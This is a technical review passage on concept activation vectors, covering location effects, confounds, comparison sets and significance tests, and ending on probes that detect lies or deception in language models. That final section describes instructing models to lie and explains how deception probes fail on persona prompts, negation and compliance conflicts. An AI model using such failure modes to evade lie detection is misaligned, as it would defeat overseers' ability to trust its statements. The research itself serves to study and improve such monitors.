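To test the map, they made concept examples for Elements with the objects in only one part of the picture. In photographs, where they could not move the objects, they greyed out either the middle or the edges. The norms were highest roughly where the concept had been visible. With ordinary examples, the norms were even across the grid when averaged over many CAVs. But each single CAV for "striped" had its own uneven pattern, which changed with the comparison examples, so an even average doesn't guarantee that any particular CAV is unaffected by location.

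Nicolson and colleagues also trained a network on classes that depend on location, such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, "striped", "triangle", "striped left" and "triangle left" had high TCAV scores, while the scores for "striped right" and "triangle right" often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. This is the result to expect from a correct measurement, because a network can only learn such a class by treating the two sides differently. They therefore present location-specific CAVs as a useful way to test whether a network responds to a concept the same way in every location.

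Location also mattered in the ImageNet network, even though none of its classes depended on location. For the class "anemone fish", at least one concept scored above random CAVs with one version of its examples (middle or edges) and below them with the other. Nicolson and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, another kind of image network, on the classes that do depend on location. In these early results, scores for the left and right versions of a concept again differed, though less than in a convolutional network. The map of norms does not work for transformers.

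Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and the sky is usually at the top, so ordinary photographs have unintended location biases. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that CAVs for "building" often responded to the upper corners of a picture, perhaps because sky there indicates that the photograph was taken outdoors.

One remedy is to flip the concept examples at random, which Nicolson and colleagues did for dark borders in pictures of skin lesions. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues instead pool the numbers before training the probe, adding up each kind over all positions. Pooling reduces a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 512 numbers each from 25,088 numbers to 512, and the CAV then has the same weights at every position. This made the response to upper corners less common. Pooling is the wrong choice if location is part of the concept, as with dark corners.

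### Why an accurate probe can have the wrong concept

Researchers often check a CAV by testing how accurately its probe classifies new images. This check cannot detect confounds that the training and test images share. If most horses in both sets stand in fields, a probe that has learned to recognise fields will pass.

In the experiment from *Probing the Probes* described earlier, probes trained without any pictures of the object were almost as accurate as ordinary ones. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also report that the two kinds of CAV had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the CAVs of two related objects, a sink and a toilet. They conclude that ordinary probes get much of their accuracy from things that accompany the object.

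The similarity is weaker evidence than it appears. The pictures for the second probe were ones the first probe had wrongly accepted, so they all had high values along the first CAV. If the activations of pictures without horses vary equally in all directions, selecting those with high values along any direction v shifts their average only along v. A second CAV trained on the selected pictures will then point along v on average, whether v represents horses or fields. Some of the accepted pictures may also show animals that look like horses and partly activate the network's representation of horses. The second probe could then have learned more about horses than its training pictures suggest.

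A direct test is to change what surrounds the object. A probe that relies on fields to detect horses should fail to find a horse in front of an office. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random images that did not contain the concept, and called the probe's accuracy on these images its "hard accuracy".

Their second measure, the segmentation score, uses outlines of the objects. The probe's output is a sum of contributions from each position in the grid, plus the constant b, which they divide equally among the positions. The score is

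segmentation score = positive contributions inside the outline ÷ all positive contributions

If the positions inside a horse's outline contribute 3 and the rest of the picture contributes 9, the score is 3 ÷ (3 + 9) = 0.25.

They applied these measures to five ways of computing a CAV. Two are the standard classifier and the pattern-based CAV. A segmentation CAV learns to predict which positions of the grid the object covers. A mixed CAV is the average of a classifier CAV and a segmentation CAV, and a joint CAV is trained on both tasks at once. The numbers in brackets are for the same methods with pooling.

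| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% (84.8%) | 55.1% (57.1%) | 0.161 (0.186) |
| Pattern-based | 80.4% (82.3%) | 53.5% (53.9%) | 0.143 (0.155) |
| Segmentation | 63.3% (72.8%) | 59.0% (60.7%) | 0.231 (0.225) |
| Mixed | 83.1% (84.8%) | 57.1% (58.6%) | 0.193 (0.205) |
| Joint | 81.5% (82.1%) | 54.4% (54.7%) | 0.147 (0.152) |

Guessing gives 50%, so no method did well once the backgrounds changed. The segmentation CAVs had the best hard accuracy and by far the worst ordinary accuracy. A researcher who chose a method by ordinary accuracy would have rejected the one that depended least on backgrounds.

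The fall from 83% to 55% probably overstates how much the classifiers relied on backgrounds. Cutting out an object and pasting it onto a random picture produces an image unlike those in the network's training data, so the network itself may represent the object less clearly. The comparison between methods is more reliable, because they were all tested on the same pasted images.

Pooling helped in almost every comparison. The paper says it always raises the segmentation score, but its table shows a small fall for the segmentation CAVs, from 0.231 to 0.225. That fall is about the size of the variation between repeated runs.

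Pattern-based CAVs had the lowest hard accuracy and, without pooling, the lowest segmentation score, although Pahde and colleagues had found them closest to the true direction. The two results are compatible because Pahde and colleagues mostly added the concept to images artificially, so it had little connection with the rest of the picture. In ordinary photographs, objects have typical surroundings, and a difference of means includes all of them. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues give the example of a feature that appears in 99 of 100 concept examples. The one exception barely changes the average, but a classifier can learn from it that the feature is unreliable. When they increased the number of concept examples from 10 to 250, classifier and segmentation CAVs became more accurate but pattern-based CAVs did not.

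Their third measure is how little the CAV responds to changes that leave the object in place, such as flipping the image, removing its colours, adding noise or replacing the background. If such a change moves the activation by Δz and the CAV v has length 1, the robustness is

robustness = 1 − average of |v · Δz| ÷ ‖Δz‖

The robustness score is 1 if the change never moves the activation along the CAV. All the methods scored between 0.908 and 0.998, but in a layer with 100,000 numbers, a direction chosen at random would score about 0.997, because almost any two directions are close to perpendicular. A useless CAV can therefore be very robust, and the score is informative only if the CAV also detects its concept.

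### Patches, objects and the number of examples

For some concepts, the researcher can choose examples that have little else in common. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, note that either patches of colour or coloured objects can define a colour. Red objects have typical shapes and settings, so a CAV trained on fire engines, strawberries and stop signs would partly represent those as well. Red patches avoid this, but they are flat and empty, unlike most red things in photographs. Using patches of other colours as the comparison examples cancels out this difference, because both sets are then equally flat and empty. Even so, the direction that separates coloured patches may not be the one that the network uses for the colour of a real object.

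Pfau and colleagues used noisy patches for colours in their ImageNet experiments. They also suggest defining red by the 100 test images with the highest intensity in the red channel. Taken literally, this rule confounds red with white, which has as much red in it as pure red does, so it could select pictures of snow. They add that each class should supply the same number of images to each concept. If most of the red images came from one class and most of the green ones from another, the CAV for red would partly represent the class.

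When several sets of examples are possible, Pfau and colleagues recommend the set whose scores vary least when the labels are randomly shuffled. This makes it easier to distinguish a real effect from noise. Low variance does not show that the examples match the concept, since pictures that share a confound could also give stable scores.

Typical examples raise a similar problem. A researcher who keeps only the clearest pictures of a concept, as with the beaches and mountains in Torralbo and colleagues' study, may get both a more accurate probe and a stronger confound.

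Studies differ in how many concept examples they use. Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures for some concepts, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used 50 in most of their tests, and Pfau and colleagues used 100 to 300. *α-TCAV* (2026) notes that the CAV depends on the number of examples and the method of computing it, even when the layer and the source of the examples stay the same. Two published scores for the same concept may therefore differ only because the studies used different numbers of examples or computed the CAV differently. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) shows that deliberately altered examples can also change the score, so someone who wants a particular result can alter the examples to get it.

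Having few examples can also make a concept look harder for a network to learn than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a network is unlikely to use a concept to recognise a class if the concept is harder to learn than the class. To compare concepts with classes, they measured how well a classifier ranked positives above negatives, adjusting for how common the positives were. The median score was 7.6% for concepts in a widely used probe dataset and 37.5% for the 365 scene classes. One method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom".

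This comparison puts the concepts at a disadvantage. The network learned the scenes by adjusting all its layers on a large training set, while each concept had only a linear probe trained on the finished network, in some cases with little more than ten positive examples. A low score could mean that the network does not represent shower curtains or screen doors clearly, or that a dozen photographs were too few to find the direction. Retraining the probes with more photographs of the same concepts would help distinguish these two explanations.

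## The comparison examples and the significance test

A CAV points away from the comparison examples, so changing those examples can change what the CAV stands for, even if its name and concept examples stay the same.

### Striped compared with what

Suppose an activation has three numbers, one for patterns of any kind, one for stripes and one for dots. The average activation is (1, 1, 0) for striped pictures, (1, 0, 1) for dotted pictures and (0.2, 0, 0) for random photographs, few of which show a pattern. If the CAV is a difference of means, "striped" is (0.8, 1, 0) against random photographs and (0, 1, −1) against dotted pictures. Three classes then have these sensitivities to "striped":

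| The class output rises with | Gradient | Compared with random photographs | Compared with dotted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pattern | (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Stripes | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Dots | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | −1 |

Comparing striped pictures with dotted ones removes the effect of patterns in general, which helps a researcher test whether stripes in particular matter. But it also gives a class that depends on dots, perhaps "ladybird", a negative sensitivity to "striped". The researcher might conclude that stripes lower the ladybird output, when dots raise it.

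Kim and colleagues call a CAV of this kind a relative CAV. They used relative CAVs in many experiments, including the one on stripes and zebras, where they compared striped pictures with dotted and meshed ones. Pfau and colleagues compare every concept with the other concepts in its group. A score from such a comparison measures the effect of one texture or colour relative to others, so it may differ from a score based on random photographs.

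### Blood vessels in skin lesions

Nicolson and colleagues found how much the comparison examples matter when they applied TCAV to skin cancer. They trained an image classifier to recognise melanoma (AUROC 0.91) and took concept examples from derm7pt, a public collection of skin lesion photographs that experts had labelled for 12 clinical concepts. For example, the visible blood vessels in a lesion ("vascular structures") could be regular, irregular or absent. Nicolson and colleagues added three possible confounders (rulers, dark corners and dark borders). For each concept, they used 70 images and trained 30 CAVs, each with a new random selection of comparison examples.

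The probes for the medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate when the comparison examples were random images. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the comparison examples were images in which the experts had labelled the concept "absent". The probes for the confounders reached 80–90%, perhaps because a ruler or a dark corner is easier to detect.

Random images make a poor comparison set if many of them show the concept. If a fraction f of them do, even a perfect detector of the concept would be marked wrong on those images. With equal numbers of concept and comparison examples, its accuracy could not exceed 1 − f/2. If half of the random images showed irregular vessels, the limit would be 75%. This could explain part of the low accuracy, but it would explain all of it only if the concept were very common.

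The "absent" images caused a different problem. Concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar CAVs. A CAV for regular vessels should point away from a CAV for irregular ones, or at least be less similar to it than to CAVs for unrelated concepts. But "regular vascular structures" had a zero or negative cosine similarity with every other concept except "irregular vascular structures", with which its similarity was 0.11. This pattern disappeared with random images. Nicolson and colleagues suspect it arose because the two opposite concepts shared a comparison set.

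A shared set could have this effect because the "absent" images have no vessels at all. Suppose an activation has one number for vessels and one for how regular they are. The average is (1, 0.9) for regular vessels, (1, −0.9) for irregular vessels and (0, 0) for images without vessels. If the random images contain equal numbers of all three, the differences of means are:

| Comparison examples | CAV for "regular" | CAV for "irregular" | Cosine similarity |
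|---|---|---|---|
| Images without vessels | (1, 0.9) | (1, −0.9) | 0.10 |
| Random images | (0.33, 0.9) | (0.33, −0.9) | −0.76 |
| Images of the opposite concept | (0, 1.8) | (0, −1.8) | −1 |

Only the third row isolates regularity. In the first row, more than half of each CAV's squared length comes from the presence of vessels, so a high score for "irregular vascular structures" could mean that vessels of any kind raise the melanoma output.

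Chance could also make the two CAVs similar. If the shared "absent" images happen to be slightly darker than average, both CAVs will point slightly towards brightness. In a layer with many numbers, two differences of means that shared a comparison set would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 even if neither concept affected the activations, as long as all the sets were the same size. Giving each concept its own half of the "absent" images would remove the similarity due to chance but not the similarity due to vessels.

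The TCAV scores did not reveal these problems. Atypical and irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and the scores for many medical concepts agreed across layers. The scores also changed little between comparison sets. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless reject both sets of medical CAVs. The CAVs based on random images barely detected their concepts, and the similarities suggest that those based on "absent" images did not represent the concepts they were named after.

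A score can be significant and consistent even when the CAV is invalid, because the score requires only a direction that regularly raises the output. For example, if lesions with irregular vessels also tend to be larger or darker, the CAV may point towards large, dark lesions. The melanoma output could then rise along that direction in every layer and with both comparison sets.

An accurate CAV does not guarantee a clear result either. For rulers, the score was higher than that of random CAVs in one layer and lower in a later layer. The probes in the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so Nicolson and colleagues had no reason to trust one layer more than the other and drew no conclusion.

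### The effect of using more comparison examples

Even when the researcher chooses the right kind of comparison examples, the particular images are usually picked at random. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau study how much the CAV depends on which images are picked. They keep the concept examples fixed and let the number N of comparison examples grow, since labelled concept examples are scarce and random images are plentiful.

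Their main theorem covers logistic regression with a penalty on large weights and has four assumptions. The comparison activations must surround the average concept activation, so that some of them lie beyond it in every direction. The classifier's constant must fall at a suitable rate as the comparison examples outnumber the concept examples. The CAV must settle on some fixed vector, β∞, as N grows. Finally, extreme activations must be rare. If βN is the CAV from N comparison examples, then for large N

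√N (βN − β∞) approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and a fixed covariance

Under one further technical condition, this implies that the variance of the CAV and of each sensitivity falls in proportion to 1/N.

The theorem shows how fast the CAV approaches β∞ as N grows. But β∞ depends on the concept examples, so a larger N does not remove a confound such as grass.

A very large comparison set can make a classifier less able to ignore grass. As N grows, the classifier gives every input a near-zero probability of being a concept example. All the concept examples then influence the boundary equally, and β∞ depends only on their number and average. In this limit, logistic regression can no longer learn from a single exception, which was its advantage over the difference of means.

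Wenkmann and Garreau tested the theory on four types of data: photographs, census records, film reviews, and images analysed by models that also process text. They varied N from 10 to 300, trained 50 CAVs for each value, and repeated the experiment ten times. They report that the variance of the CAV fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, while the variance of the TCAV score stayed approximately constant in most settings.

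Their own fitted curves support only part of this. Each has the form a/N + b, where b is the variance that would remain however large N became. For three texture concepts in one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, the curves give these values:

| Method | Variance of the CAV | Fall from N = 10 to N = 300 | Variance of the TCAV score | Fall from N = 10 to N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.0106 | 21-fold | 0.0429/N + 0.00033 | 9.8-fold |
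| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.0999 | 6.9-fold | 0.0396/N + 0.00134 | 3.6-fold |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 1.6-fold | 0.0168/N + 0.00307 | 1.5-fold |

A variance proportional to 1/N would fall 30-fold over this range. The difference of means comes fairly close to that in this layer, but the support vector machine does not. For logistic regression, b makes up about 80% of the CAV's variance at N = 300. Under the theorem, b should be zero when N is large enough, so either N was still too small for the theorem to apply or something else varied between runs, such as where the training algorithm stopped.

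The variance of the score was not constant either. For logistic regression it fell from 0.0053 to 0.0015, so the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.073 to 0.038. Wenkmann and Garreau give five more curves for logistic regression, covering another layer of ResNet-50 and two layers each of a text model and an image-text model. In these, the variance falls by a factor of 2.3 to 10. Elsewhere in the paper they write that the variance first falls and then levels off, which fits the curves better. For ResNet-50, it falls by only 15% between N = 100 and N = 300.

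### Borderline images

Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the levelling off to images with a sensitivity close to zero. Suppose an image's sensitivity would settle at s if N were unlimited, and its variance between runs is τ²/N. The probability of a positive sensitivity is then

P(S > 0) = Φ(√N × s/τ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If s is zero, the probability is 50% for every N. If s/τ is 0.01, it is 51% for N = 10, 57% for N = 300 and still only 84% for N = 10,000.

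These images make the score unstable because their sensitivities all depend on the same CAV and can change sign together. In a class of 100 images, for example, 40 might have clearly positive sensitivities and 40 clearly negative ones, while the other 20 share the same gradient and have a sensitivity that converges to zero. The score is then either 0.6 or 0.4, with equal probability, however many comparison examples the researcher uses.

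But the score's variance can level off permanently only if the sensitivities of a group of images converge to exactly zero. If the sensitivities are spread smoothly around zero, fewer images are borderline as N grows, and the score's variance should eventually fall as 1/N too. Some of the levelling off in the table may have a simpler cause, which is that the CAV's own variance levelled off. The scores stabilized least for the methods whose CAVs stabilized least.

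### Several small runs or one large run

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using as many comparison examples as possible to get a stable direction, for instance for steering a model or removing a bias. They favour the difference of means, which had the lowest variance for a given amount of computing time in their test on census records. To get a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the comparison examples between several runs and averaging the scores.

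The fitted curves show why averaging helps. If a researcher divides R comparison examples equally between k runs, each run has N = R/k examples, and the variance of the average score is

(a/N + b) ÷ k = a/R + b/k

Dividing the examples leaves the first part unchanged and shrinks the second. With R = 2,000 and the curve for logistic regression, a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.037 and the average of 20 runs has one of about 0.009. (The figure for the single run assumes that the curve holds far beyond N = 300.)

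However, the average can be stable at the wrong value. Suppose s/τ is 0.1 for every image in a class, so the score would be 1 if the CAV were exact. One run with 2,000 comparison examples gives a score very close to 1. Twenty runs with 100 examples each give an average of about Φ(1) = 0.84, and 200 runs with 10 examples each give about 0.62. Smaller runs make each CAV noisier, which moves the average closer to 0.5. Two researchers who divide the same 2,000 images differently could therefore both report stable scores that disagree.

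In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues object to dividing the examples for this reason. They train one CAV on all the examples and replace the count of positive signs with a gradual measure. Each image contributes

Φ(κ × S/τ)

where S is its sensitivity and τ is now the standard deviation that S would have across new samples of examples. The score is the average contribution over the class. With κ = 1, an image whose sensitivity is five standard deviations above zero contributes almost 1. One whose sensitivity is 0.05 standard deviations above zero contributes 0.52, where the usual score would count it as 1.

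Their model assumes that sensitivities are normally distributed and that there is no prior expectation about the sign. Under these assumptions, this contribution is the probability that the image's true sensitivity is positive. If κ is 1/√(k − 1), the score has the same expected value as the average of k separate runs, and its variance is no larger. Schnoor and colleagues estimate that the variance is roughly a third lower. Like averaging, this setting shifts the score towards 0.5, so a researcher who objects to that shift should prefer κ = 1.

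This method prevents borderline images from counting as strong evidence, but it does not change the direction of the CAV. If the direction includes grass, an image whose output depends on grass can still contribute almost 1.

### Testing a score against chance

For the significance test mentioned earlier, Kim and colleagues compute the TCAV score repeatedly, typically 500 times, with new comparison examples each time. A t-test then compares the mean score with 0.5, the value they expect if the concept has no consistent effect:

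t = (mean score − 0.5) ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √number of runs)

The further t is from 0, the less likely it is that chance alone moved the mean away from 0.5. The researcher accepts the concept if the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a t at least this far from 0, is below a chosen threshold.

The number of runs strongly affects t. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.05, a mean score of 0.51 gives a t of 4.5, which is highly significant. Yet a score of 0.51 means the concept raises the output for barely more than half of the class. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the mean probably differs from 0.5, but not that the concept matters much.

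Nicolson and colleagues instead compare the concept's CAVs with random CAVs, each computed from a pair of random image sets. They test whether the two groups have different mean scores using Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances, and require a p-value below 0.01. They report that random CAVs often have a mean score very close to 0.5. This is expected by symmetry, because exchanging the two random sets reverses the CAV and turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3. Random CAVs can still show when 0.5 is the wrong reference, for example when many sensitivities are exactly zero and so never count as positive.

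Both versions compare means, and random CAVs can have extreme scores even if their mean is 0.5. Suppose 30 CAVs for a concept have a mean score of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the scores of 30 random CAVs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Welch's test gives a t of about 5.4, which is highly significant. But 40% of the random CAVs have scores at least as far from 0.5 as the concept's mean. The concept's scores are consistent because all its CAVs share concept examples, whereas each random CAV can point in a different direction.

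A researcher who tests many concepts will also find some significant by chance. For ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues selected 16 concepts and 6 classes, which makes 96 combinations in each layer. If none had a real effect, about five would pass a threshold of 0.05 and about one would pass 0.01. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 ÷ 96, or about 0.0005. Kim and colleagues divided by 2, which is far too small for a study that reports dozens of combinations.

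### Shuffling the labels

Pfau and colleagues argue that the t-test itself is the problem, because it underestimates how much the scores of meaningless CAVs vary. Their method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), replaces it with a permutation test. They shuffle the labels of the examples at random, so that a picture of stripes may now have the label "dotted", and train a new CAV on the shuffled labels. After doing this 500 times, they calculate

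p = share of shuffled CAVs whose scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the real score

In the example with evenly spread random scores, this kind of test would give a p-value of about 0.4 instead of a highly significant result. More shuffles make the estimate of p more precise but do not push it towards zero, whereas adding runs to the t-test can make almost any small difference significant.

Pfau and colleagues compared the two methods on pairs of concepts and classes that seemed unrelated, namely colours for aprons and textures for great white sharks. They counted every significant result as a false positive.

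| Method | Colours and aprons, before correction | Colours and aprons, after correction | Textures and sharks, before correction | Textures and sharks, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV with a t-test | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RCAV with a permutation test | 5% | 0% | 13% | 0% |

The Bonferroni correction did not help TCAV, because it cannot correct p-values that are far too small. But some of these false positives may be small real effects, since nobody knows whether the network ignores colour when it recognises an apron. RCAV also differs from TCAV in both its significance test and its measure of sensitivity. TCAV uses the gradient, while RCAV moves the activation a fixed distance along the CAV and measures how the class probability changes. Applying the permutation test to ordinary TCAV scores would show how much of the improvement comes from the test.

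A low false positive rate is useful only if the test can still find real effects, and strict correction makes them harder to find. With three concepts and five layers, the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 15 = 0.0033, so a result is significant only if at most one of the 500 shuffled CAVs reaches the real score. Pfau and colleagues note that the number of shuffles must grow with the number of layers tested.

The permutation test can also fail on ordinary TCAV scores. When a layer is followed only by a linear step, each CAV's score is 0 or 1, so every shuffled score is as far from 0.5 as the real one. The p-value is then 1, and no concept can be significant.

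Shuffling does not expose a confound either. If 27 of 30 striped pictures and 3 of 30 comparison pictures show grass, shuffling spreads both the grass and the stripes about equally over the two sets. The real CAV can therefore differ from the shuffled ones because of the grass alone.

### The same concept examples in every run

According to Nicolson and colleagues, researchers usually train each CAV with the same concept examples and a different random set. Adding runs therefore gives no evidence about other examples of the concept, just as adding participants to a brain study that shows everyone the same nouns gives no evidence about other nouns.

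Suppose the mean score is 0.55 and the standard deviation between runs is 0.05. The t-value is 3.2 after 10 runs and 5.5 after 30, although the researcher has not added a single new concept example. Now suppose that the score would also vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 between different sets of concept examples. That variation affects every run equally, so averaging the runs does not reduce it. The standard error for a conclusion about the concept in general is

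√(0.1² + 0.05² ÷ number of runs)

| Number of runs | t-value in the usual test | Difference from 0.5 divided by the full standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 5.5 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 22 | 0.50 |

The figure of 0.1 is invented, and the real one will differ between concepts. A researcher can estimate it only by varying the concept examples as well. Wenkmann and Garreau did this in a separate experiment, drawing different numbers of concept examples from a fixed pool. For all four types of data, the CAVs and the sensitivities generally became more stable as the number of concept examples grew. The TCAV scores changed less regularly, again because of borderline images.

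That experiment measures the effect of drawing other examples from the same pool. Schnoor and colleagues allow for the same kind of variation by treating both the concept examples and the comparison examples as random samples. Neither approach accounts for a pool that represents the concept badly, and Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a larger set of concept examples can still be poor. As with resampling in RSA, a confound shared by the whole pool does not show up as variation between samples.

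In the melanoma study, all 30 CAVs for a concept used the same 70 lesions. A significant score for irregular blood vessels therefore does not show that 70 other lesions with irregular vessels would have given the same result.

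## Text examples and probes for truth and deception in language models

Researchers train truth and deception probes for language models much as they train a probe for stripes, but with sentences or conversations instead of photographs. False or deceptive texts are the concept examples, and true or honest texts are the comparison examples. The two sets usually differ in other ways too, just as photographs of horses show fields more often than other photographs do.

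### How a truth or deception probe works

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer produces an activation for every token. Researchers take the activation of one token, often the last, or average the activations over the tokens of an answer. They usually train a logistic regression classifier on these activations and score it by its AUROC on other texts.

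A truth probe separates true statements from false ones, while a lie probe separates answers the model believes from answers it does not. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's belief as what it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. Deception probes also cover other behaviour, such as hiding insider trading.

### What else changes when a text is false

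The easiest way to collect lies is to instruct a model to lie, but then every lie follows such an instruction. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, asked Gemma 3 models 1,000 factual questions under two system prompts (text that tells a model how to behave), one with instructions to answer honestly and the other with instructions to answer falsely. The models gave the correct answer in 29–41% of the examples meant to be deceptive. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe detected these correct answers as easily as the real lies, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 respectively. The probe therefore detects the instruction to lie, or perhaps an intention to follow it, rather than whether the answer is false.

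*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analyses 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the system prompt, far more than to the other training data, the layer or the choice of tokens.

True answers also tend to be the ones a model is more likely to write. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared honest and false answers to the same questions and found that the model gave the honest answer a higher probability in 83% of pairs. Researchers sometimes use off-policy data, meaning answers they write themselves and insert as if the model had produced them. A probe could then learn to detect text that the model would not have written. Al Zami and colleagues cite evidence from Kirch and colleagues that probes do worse when their training text comes from outside the model.

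Negation can reverse a probe's answers. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, recount that Levinstein and Herrmann found probes that worked on plain statements but failed on negated ones, and that Bürger and colleagues explained this with a two-dimensional representation of truth. In a simplified version, one number in the activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A second number equals the first for plain statements but has the opposite sign for negated ones.

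| Statement | Activation | Output of a probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and true | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Plain and false | (−1, −1) | −1.4 |
| Negated and true | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| Negated and false | (−1, 1) | 0.2 |

A researcher who trains only on plain statements could get this probe, because it perfectly separates the true ones from the false ones. On negated statements, it ranks every false one above every true one, so its AUROC is 0. On a test set with equal numbers of true plain, false plain, true negated and false negated statements, its AUROC is 0.75, which hides the reversal.

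### A comparison of lie detectors

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight linear probes from earlier work, one of them in two versions, and a new one of their own. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 personas who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer or a Harry Potter wizard, for a total of 8,916 answers. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the same model says as the default assistant.

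In this dataset, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so the system prompt alone reveals the label. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a second version in which both answers follow the persona prompt. They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with another property. In the likelihood test, earlier rounds of a game reward wrong answers, so the model assigns a higher probability to another wrong answer. In the persona belief test, the model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but need not say so. In the compliance test, the correct answer to a sum is in the wrong kind of brackets and the incorrect answer is in the required kind.

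The table gives each probe's AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Training examples | Each answer with its own prompt | Both with the persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | True and false statements outside a chat | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | The same statements as a chat model's answers | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
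| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Zou RepE | Facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Cooney Did-You-Lie | Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
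| Cundy DolusChat | Honest and dishonest answers in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| MacDiarmid Contrast Pair | "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description | "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | Statements as in Marks/Bürger Lie, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

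Most probes did well when the prompt revealed the label. When both answers had the persona prompt, the Cooney probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and the Goldowsky-Dill RepE probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The score of the Cundy probe, whose training examples pair honest and dishonest answers in the same context, hardly changed.

In this version, the model would not normally give the true answers as that persona, so unfamiliar text might explain the drop. To check this, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the assistant prompt, which makes the false answers the unfamiliar ones. The Cooney probe then scored 0.991, and all ten probes averaged 0.798, compared with an average of 0.676 under the persona prompt. Unfamiliar text alone therefore cannot explain the drop. But after the assistant prompt, the true answers are also the likely and compliant ones, so the high scores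 do not show that the probes detect truth.

The compliance results suggest that most of the earlier probes respond strongly to whether an answer follows instructions. But a test with mismatched brackets shows only which property a probe follows when truth and compliance conflict, not how much of its usual accuracy comes from compliance.

The new probe's extra training examples include a system prompt that says to answer "No" to every question, followed by a question whose correct answer is "Yes". The researcher inserts both answers and labels "Yes" as honest. Truth and compliance conflict in these examples, so the probe cannot rely on compliance. When von Klinski and colleagues added such examples to the Marks/Bürger Lie data without adding new topics, the score rose from 0.105 to 1.000 on compliance and from 0.885 to 0.975 with the persona prompt. This is strong evidence that the training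 examples caused the earlier failures. The perfect scores on compliance and likelihood are less impressive because the extra examples target those properties.

The differences in the table come partly from the choice of token, not only from the training examples. Von Klinski and colleagues kept each probe's original choice of token, and moving the Marks/Bürger Truth probe from the last token of the statement to the token that ends the model's turn raised its score from 0.628 to 0.900.

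The failures also appeared in the Gemma models, though not always in the same probes. Zou RepE fell from 0.982 to 0.201 in Gemma 3 when both answers had the persona prompt. The new probe scored at least 0.900 on both versions of the persona dataset in all three models, although the Cundy probe scored higher in Gemma 3 (0.934 against 0.900). In Gemma 4, the Cooney probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests of other properties but only 0.171 with the persona prompt, so the low score must have a cause that none of these tests covers.

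### What a score far below 0.5 means

A probe whose output is unrelated to truth would score about 0.5. To score 0.1, a probe has to put 90% of the pairs in the wrong order, which requires information related to truth. Reversing that probe's output would give a score of 0.9.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how the training examples can cause such a reversal. In a simple game, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. A researcher who trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies cannot tell whether it has learned the true bit or the answer that the game calls for, because the two are always the same. With a rival they are always opposite, so for any such probe

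AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the answer the game calls for = 1

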